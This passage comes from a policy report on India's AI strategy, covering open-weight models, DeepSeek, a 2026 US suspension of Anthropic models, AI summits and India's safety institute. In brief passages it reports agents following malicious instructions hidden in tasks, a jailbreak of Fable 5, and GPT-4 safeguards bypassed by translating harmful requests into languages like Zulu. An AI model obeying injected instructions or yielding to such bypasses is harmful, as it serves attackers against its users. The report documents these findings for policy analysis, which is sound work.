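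Pratyush Kumar, Sarvam's co-founder, said the larger model beat the original R1 on most benchmarks. That was an achievement for a small company, but it put India's best effort level with a Chinese model that had been free to download for thirteen months. The work showed that Indian engineers could train a large model at a modest cost, as the DeepSeek panel had hoped, but Indian companies that wanted the strongest model still had to look abroad, largely to American and Chinese suppliers.

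### American open weights as an alternative to DeepSeek

Participants in the Track 1.5 meeting on AI infrastructure wanted India to choose American open models. Chaudhuri and Mohanty report that many Indian developers take an open-weight model and fine-tune it, or train it further, on data they have collected themselves. The participants proposed that the two governments issue a joint statement supporting open models. India would get wider use of AI, and the United States would keep its lead. The statement would also promise that American export controls would not apply to open weights, so that developers could safely build on "trusted" models instead of "untrusted but accessible" ones, a phrase that can only mean models like DeepSeek's.

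Tarun Chhabra made a similar case on stage. According to Carnegie India's summary, he said buyers should use trusted suppliers because of the security risks of models like DeepSeek, and that Meta's Llama was a workable open-weight alternative. He added that there were no plans for export controls on such models. Chhabra had left government in January, so he could not commit the Trump administration to anything.

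Two of the summit's sponsors, Meta and IBM, publish open-weight models and stood to gain if India officially preferred American ones. Meta also sent speakers to three of the summit's panels, including the one on TRUST.

The security risk depends on how DeepSeek is used. Anyone who uses its app or website sends data to a company under Chinese law, which was the main reason several governments restricted it. A user who downloads the weights and runs them on an Indian server sends nothing to China. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for information technology, had announced in January 2025 that India would host DeepSeek this way. The finance ministry's warning against AI tools on office devices covered ChatGPT as well as DeepSeek.

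The second risk is in the model itself, so downloading it doesn't remove the risk. In September 2025 a testing centre within the US Commerce Department reported that agents running on a later version of R1 were twelve times as likely to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks as agents running on leading American models. It also found that DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese government positions. The US government has an interest in the results, but the models' weights are public, so others can repeat the tests. The results support Chhabra's advice to be careful, though they don't show that Llama was good enough to replace R1.

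Llama was a weak candidate by April 2025. Meta had released Llama 4 six days before Chhabra spoke, and developers received it coolly. Meta also had no open reasoning model to compare with R1, and Llama's licence required the largest technology companies to ask for permission to use it. In July Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". The White House published a plan that same month to encourage American open-weight models, so the policy that the meeting wanted had support in Washington. But by late 2026 the strongest open-weight models were Chinese, and an Indian developer who insisted on an American one had to accept a weaker model.

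Participants were asking for an exemption from export controls that they already had. The Diffusion Rule restricted the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted any that a developer had published, and the administration abandoned the rule a month after the summit. A promise never to restrict open models is harder to justify, because users can strip the safeguards out of a downloaded model and nobody can recall it. If open models become able to carry out serious cyberattacks, any American government will want the freedom to stop their release.

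### The order of June 2026

The first American restriction to hurt Indian users applied to closed models. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which Chhabra had by then joined, to stop all foreign nationals from using its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own foreign staff. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, but it kept its other models running.

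The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards, that could help users find flaws in software. The company replied that these flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. The department lifted it on 30 June after a review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Users began to get the models back the next day (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, 2026).

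India is Anthropic's second-largest market, and the reaction there was strong. *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) describes calls to use open-source and Chinese models, and a proposal for a fund of 500 billion rupees (about $5 billion) a year, some twenty times the annual spending of the IndiaAI Mission. In *The Anthropic Suspension*, Singh (2026), a major general, presents the episode as a reason to invest heavily in Indian AI.

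Indian officials raised the matter in Washington at a meeting of the Pax Silica countries. On 25 June, when both models were still off, S. Krishnan of MeitY told the South China Morning Post that the Americans had spoken of not withdrawing a technology after granting access to it. "I think that was an assurance," he added (Seth, 2026, *US assures India over AI 'kill switch' as 'Pax Silica' expands*). The assurance as he described it would not help India if Washington refused to release a model there. Krishnan also said that the Americans were considering a review of models before release.

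The order damaged Nilekani's position less than it may seem. A company with a narrow application could move to another model, including Anthropic's older ones, and wait nineteen days. But his advice not to lose sleep assumed that foreign models would stay on sale, and since June 2026 a careful buyer has to plan for losing access to one. An Indian model would offer some protection, but downloading an open-weight model is much cheaper. No government can switch off a copy that already runs on an Indian server, whether the weights are American, Chinese or Indian, though its owner may have to do without the next version. An Indian model would still depend on foreign chips, although existing chips would keep working if Washington stopped new sales.

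### Digital sovereignty at the tenth summit

Carnegie India took up the question again at the tenth summit, on 3 December 2026, with a panel called *Digital Sovereignty: Balancing Autonomy and Access*. The speakers included Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, who was president of the Carnegie Endowment at the time of the Sambhavna summit. Business Standard's *India must be at the table in the AI debate* (2026) reports that he wanted India to take part in debates that usually concern only the United States and China. But he also argued that democracies must remain among the leaders in AI, "even if that sometimes means export controls", because a model that finds software flaws can also help people exploit them. He was speaking less than six months after an export control had shut down Anthropic's best products.

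Kishore Balaji of IBM said that sovereignty meant control and choice for customers and governments, and that a fully sovereign set of technologies "may not be possible or even necessary". He said India could combine foreign infrastructure with its own data and models. Ashish Arora, who runs the data-centre company Nxtra by Airtel, expected much of India's growth in data centres to come from customers abroad, and said the country therefore had to stay open to foreign technology. He accepted tighter controls for defence and banking. Linda Griffin of Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, was more worried about dependence on suppliers. "Closed systems create dependencies; open systems create capacity," she said, and she wanted governments to consider what it would cost them to switch suppliers.

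Each speaker's view suited their employer, and the newspaper's list of participants includes no Indian company that builds large models. Griffin's test is still the most useful of these ideas, because a government can apply it to one contract at a time. A tourism chatbot that can switch models in a week doesn't need an Indian one, but there is a much stronger case for using one in a military system that would take a year to switch, or at least for running open weights on machines that India controls.

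Jaishankar, who spoke at the summit the same day, saw a danger in openness too. He said that technology was spreading too fast for any country to control the world order as before, and that open-source work had sped this up. In January 2025 the American investor Marc Andreessen had called R1 AI's "Sputnik moment". Open Magazine's *AI, innovation and geopolitics* (2026) reports that Jaishankar said there was no such moment, because the technology is commercial and widely available. His example was the Houthis, the armed movement in Yemen, who have used AI to make up for their lack of resources. Open weights would protect India if a supplier changed its mind, but they are just as available to groups that attack the shipping India's trade depends on.

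## AI governance, safety institutes and India's AI summit

The spread of open models that worried Jaishankar also makes AI harder to regulate, because one country's law has little effect on a model that people can download anywhere. Governments have discussed this and other problems at international summits since 2023. India was preparing to host the fourth, and speakers at the Sambhavna summit debated what it should achieve.

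### From safety to "impact"

Britain hosted the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It concerned the dangers of the most advanced models, which might help people build weapons or might escape human control. At the second, in Seoul, sixteen AI companies promised to define which risks they would consider intolerable and to hold back any model that posed them. South Korea also put innovation and inclusion on the agenda. The Paris meeting added public-interest AI, the future of work and global governance, according to the Carnegie Endowment programme.

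| Summit | Main subject | Backers of the main statement | Did the US sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Safety of the most advanced models | 28 countries and the EU | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | 27 countries and the EU | Yes |
| Paris, February 2025 | Public-interest AI, work, innovation, governance | About 60 | No |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Practical uses of AI and access to it | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Yes |

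S. Krishnan of MeitY, the ministry organising India's summit, gave a keynote on 12 April. He said earlier summits had been about safety and action, and "now we believe it is time to start talking about impact". The Tribune's *Besides domestic deployment, India wants to see AI usage in Global South* reports that he expected AI to make industries more productive and government more efficient. He wanted India to lead on behalf of the Global South by sharing its experience of combining AI with DPI. He also spoke of sharing computing power, which was ambitious given that India had 15,000 subsidised GPUs for its own users.

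Krishnan said India had decided "right from the beginning" not to be dogmatic about safety and regulation. But in March 2024 his ministry advised companies to get government permission before offering untested AI models to Indians. It dropped the requirement two weeks later after start-ups protested.

ThePrint's *‘Y2K moment, India looking to lead the global AI race’* (2025) quotes him as saying regulation "should not be about guardrails that throttle opportunity". He also said the coming summit should be judged by whether it produced real commitments and measurable results. "If you chase investment numbers, you won't get enough conversions," he said.

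He then joined a panel with Henri Verdier, France's ambassador for digital affairs; Sunil Abraham, a policy director at Meta India; and Nitarshan Rajkumar, a vice-chair of the group drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to Carnegie India, the panellists wanted India to focus on a few fields where AI could do measurable good and to include African countries. They favoured rules that enable the use of AI over rules that merely constrain it.

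Verdier warned that innovation alone does not guarantee progress, and said governments must make sure AI serves "existential needs" such as health, agriculture and education. At Bletchley, people had used "existential" for threats to humanity's survival. His warning was sound, since a start-up has little reason to build a crop-disease tool for farmers who can't pay for it unless a government or charity pays instead. It also makes little sense to choose between safety and impact in health, because a diagnostic tool that misses tuberculosis is neither safe nor useful.

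"Rules that enable" can mean rules that help people adopt AI, since a hospital may adopt a tool sooner if the law makes clear who is liable for a wrong diagnosis. Companies may also use the phrase to ask for fewer obligations. Developers of the most powerful models who sign the code that Rajkumar was helping to draft agree to assess and reduce serious risks. Meta, Abraham's employer, announced three months later that it would not sign the code.

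### Three routes to international rules

Speakers in other sessions disagreed about how countries should make rules together. The panel on *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, which included Abhishek Singh of MeitY and Stefan Schnorr of Germany's digital ministry, favoured national regulations aligned across countries. A company could then test and document a product once for many markets, while national courts and regulators still enforced the rules. Alignment would benefit the companies that employed most of the panellists, but it would also help small exporters without legal departments.

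Regulatory alignment only works if governments want similar laws. The panel's two examples are far apart, since the EU's AI Act is a binding law with fines, while the Hiroshima code of conduct, which the G7 countries agreed on in 2023, is voluntary. Smaller countries may also end up copying rules written for a larger market.

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology, argued in a video message for a global framework. He feared that separate national strategies would widen the gap between rich and poor countries and leave the Global South without influence. He wanted AI governance to be inclusive, serve the public interest, handle data responsibly, involve companies and civil society, and respect the UN Charter, human rights and the UN's development goals. He based his case on the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in September 2024.

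The UN's great advantage is that every country has a seat, including those that use AI without building much of it, but it can't compel the countries where the strongest models come from. Gill praised two new UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance. By April 2025 governments had agreed on them only in principle, and the General Assembly set them up that August. The United States voted against the panel's forty members when the Assembly approved them in February 2026. At India's AI summit the same month, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected centralised oversight of AI (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The panel can still give poorer countries scientific advice that they could not easily produce themselves.

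The panel on AI and cybersecurity recommended voluntary norms about how states behave, whatever technology they use. A norm against attacking hospitals, for instance, applies equally to human hackers and AI agents, so nobody has to rewrite it when the technology changes. Governments that would refuse a treaty may also accept a norm. The panellists conceded that voluntary norms may work less well than binding rules, and events in December 2015 support this. That month, the UN General Assembly called on states to follow norms that included one against damaging critical infrastructure. The same month, hackers cut off power to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Norms for states also barely cover companies whose models cause harm without any government's involvement.

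Some of the panellists seem to have wanted more than this. In ANI's *Global experts call for AI safety, regulation, and international cooperation* (2025), Ernst Noorman, the Dutch ambassador for cyber affairs, praised the influence of the EU's AI Act and argued that people adopt technology when they trust it. The act is binding and specific to AI, the opposite of what the panel recommended. Maria Adebahr of the German foreign office expected AI to increase cyberattacks and wanted states to respond individually, in coalitions and through the UN. Sachin Kakkar of Google was more optimistic, expecting AI to take over routine security work and give defenders the advantage.

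To show that countries can still cooperate, the panel cited the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, from March 2024. PBS's *The UN adopts a resolution backing efforts to ensure artificial intelligence is* (2024) reports that the United States sponsored the text with 123 other countries and that the Assembly adopted it by consensus, with the support of all 193 members. Carnegie India writes that 120 countries adopted it, but that is roughly the number of co-sponsors. ANI quotes Noorman as saying that "twenty countries" supported it, probably a mishearing of 120. China and Russia joined the consensus, which strengthens the panel's point. But the resolution is not binding, and a government can join a consensus without changing its policy.

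### The recommendation for a safety institute

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests AI models and studies their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two at the time of the Bletchley summit. Britain's institute examines leading models, often before release, for abilities such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack. It can't ban a model, and it relies on companies to give it early access.

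No public session at the Sambhavna summit was devoted to AI safety institutes. Carnegie India mentions them in one line of its recommendations, suggesting that India could lead on AI governance partly by "setting up an AI Safety Institute rooted in democratic values". The organisers don't mention an institute in their summaries of Krishnan's keynote, the panel that followed or the closed-door discussion of India's summit, although Rajkumar had helped found Britain's. In the summary of the closed-door discussion, "rooted in democratic values" describes a model of governance, so it is unclear who proposed the institute, or whether the organisers merged two ideas when they wrote the recommendations.

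The recommendation was also ten weeks out of date, because Vaishnaw, the IT minister, had announced an IndiaAI Safety Institute on 30 January 2025. The government told parliament in December 2024 that it had consulted companies, academics and civil society groups about the institute's design (Rajya Sabha (2024)).

The institute has a "hub-and-spoke" structure, with the IndiaAI Mission as the hub and universities, companies and other partners taking on individual projects. The Press Information Bureau's *With robust and high end Common computing facility in place* (2025) lists the first eight projects. The Indian Institute of Technology in Jodhpur was to work on machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular data from a trained model. Other teams were developing ways to reduce bias, protect privacy, explain a model's decisions and audit algorithms. A second call for proposals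 covered watermarks, deepfake detection and stress tests.

This arrangement is cheap and uses expertise that India already has. It also directs research towards Indian languages and social conditions, which foreign institutes are less likely to study. But a network of separate projects is poorly suited to testing a powerful new model in the weeks before its release, and none of the eight projects was specifically about dangerous capabilities. The institute also belongs to the programme that funds Indian models, so it may have to criticise models that the programme paid for. The recommendation doesn't explain "democratic values", which could have meant independence from that programme.

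### The guidelines of November 2025

MeitY appointed a committee in July 2025 to write guidelines on AI governance. Its members included Amlan Mohanty of Carnegie India, who had moderated the *Promise* panel, and Abhishek Singh. In the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), published that November, the committee concluded that the risks of AI did not yet justify a separate law. It wanted regulators in fields such as finance to apply existing laws to AI, and companies to adopt voluntary safeguards, some of which might become compulsory later. One of the guidelines' seven principles, "Innovation over Restraint", is that responsible innovation should come before caution when other things are equal.

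The guidelines are close to what Krishnan had asked for in April. They leave India with little to align with the EU's AI Act, despite the *Promise* panel's hopes. But they take risks seriously in places. The committee proposed a national database of AI incidents and said a company's liability should depend on its role and the care it took. To address loss of control over AI systems, it recommended human review of critical decisions and automatic circuit breakers where people can't react fast enough.

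A month later the government said the guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems" (Press Information Bureau (2025)). The guidelines have no legal force, so this is true only where an existing law or regulator restricts a system.

The committee wanted the safety institute to test AI systems, draft standards, advise regulators and represent India abroad. It described the institute as "recently established", but three months later the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026) listed it among the new institutions that the guidelines recommended establishing. In March 2026 a government magazine, New India Samachar (2026), reported that the institute was working to build trust and that tools were under development. The Mission had chosen five more projects in October 2025, mostly on deepfakes. This research is useful, but it is far from the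 regular testing of leading models that the British institute does.

The committee also wanted the institute to join the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which ten members, including Kenya and Singapore but not India, had launched in San Francisco in November 2024. Members share methods and run joint tests, so a small institute doesn't have to develop everything itself. The network and some of its members have since dropped the word "safety" from their names, as the summits have. Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new names don't necessarily mean different work, since the American centre went on to test DeepSeek's models. An obvious way for India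 to contribute would be to take part in joint testing in many languages.

### What the AI Impact Summit produced

Carnegie India and the foreign ministry held another Innovation Dialogue on 11 December 2025, this time in New Delhi as an official lead-up event to the AI Impact Summit. Carnegie India's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025* (2025) describes talks by people who use AI in farming, health and education, and discussions of computing power and data quality. The programme closely followed Krishnan's idea of impact, and the organisers' description doesn't mention safety.

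The AI Impact Summit ran from 16 to 21 February 2026. About 118 countries took part, according to The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). It was the first summit in the series held in the Global South, so it met the demand for inclusion that speakers had made in April. Eighty-eight countries and organisations endorsed its declaration at first, and the final list from the Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has ninety-two. The United States and Britain both signed, although they had refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration.

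Governments could sign easily because the declaration requires almost nothing of them. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never mentions "safety" or "risk". In the short passage on "Secure and Trusted AI", governments recognise the importance of security, voluntary measures by industry and "appropriate policy frameworks". They also welcome a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice, which could help a country without its own institute if somebody maintains it. The closed-door group in April had wanted India's summit to address export controls and continue the commitments of earlier summits, but the declaration mentions neither.

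In the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, AI companies agreed to publish anonymous, aggregated data on how people use their systems and to improve testing in underrepresented languages and cultures. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta among the companies, along with Indian developers such as Sarvam. India thus delivered the voluntary corporate commitments that the Sambhavna recommendations had called for.

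Unlike the Seoul commitments, neither promise obliges a company to hold back a dangerous model. But better language testing could improve safety as well as access. In 2023 researchers at Brown University found they could often get past GPT-4's safeguards by translating harmful requests into languages such as Zulu. Hundreds of millions of people in India might use AI in languages that developers have tested less thoroughly than English.

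The results were mixed by Krishnan's own test, since investment figures dominated the news. Vaishnaw expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years. Reliance Industries pledged $110 billion over seven years, and Adani Group pledged $100 billion by 2035. If those pledges make up much of the total, as Nolan thinks likely, most of the money can't arrive within two years.

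### The dispute over safety

Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, said that people at the summit had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but only in the corridors. None of this appeared in the official outcome. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was pleased that there were any commitments and hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Apar Gupta of the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, objected to the format, telling the journalist Murali Krishnan (2026), in *India's AI governance push takes center stage at summit*, that it treated technology companies as the equals of governments and let them shape the rules meant for them.

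S. Krishnan acknowledged the Indian government's change of emphasis in CSIS's *Previewing India's AI Impact Summit with MeitY Secretary S. Krishnan*, saying in December 2025, "We have tried to move away from the emphasis on safety." He argued that AI offers India a rare chance to catch up with richer countries and threatens fewer of its jobs, because a smaller share of Indians do office work. He said existing laws already cover deepfakes and personal data, and India could legislate later, after seeing how other countries' laws worked. At the summit, Vaishnaw said that governments "must also find collective solutions for mitigating risks", according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*.

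Courts and regulators can deal with familiar harms as they arise, so waiting is a reasonable policy for those. It works less well for a model that could help carry out a serious cyberattack, because Indian law gives no regulator a general power to examine such a model before its release. India could leave these examinations to Britain and the United States, but it would then depend on their tests as well as their companies' models.

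Krishnan also relied on voluntary compliance, citing social media companies' good record. Two months later his ministry imposed binding rules on the same companies. The rules took effect on 20 February 2026, during the summit. They require platforms to put permanent labels on AI-generated content and to remove items within three hours of the authorities flagging them, or two hours if the material is sexual. Prateek Waghre of the Tech Global Institute expected the deadlines to lead to more takedowns and harm Indians' rights. Pawan Duggal, a lawyer who specialises in AI, welcomed the labels but said they dealt with only a small part of the problem. He wanted a comprehensive AI law, which the government's committee had rejected three months earlier.
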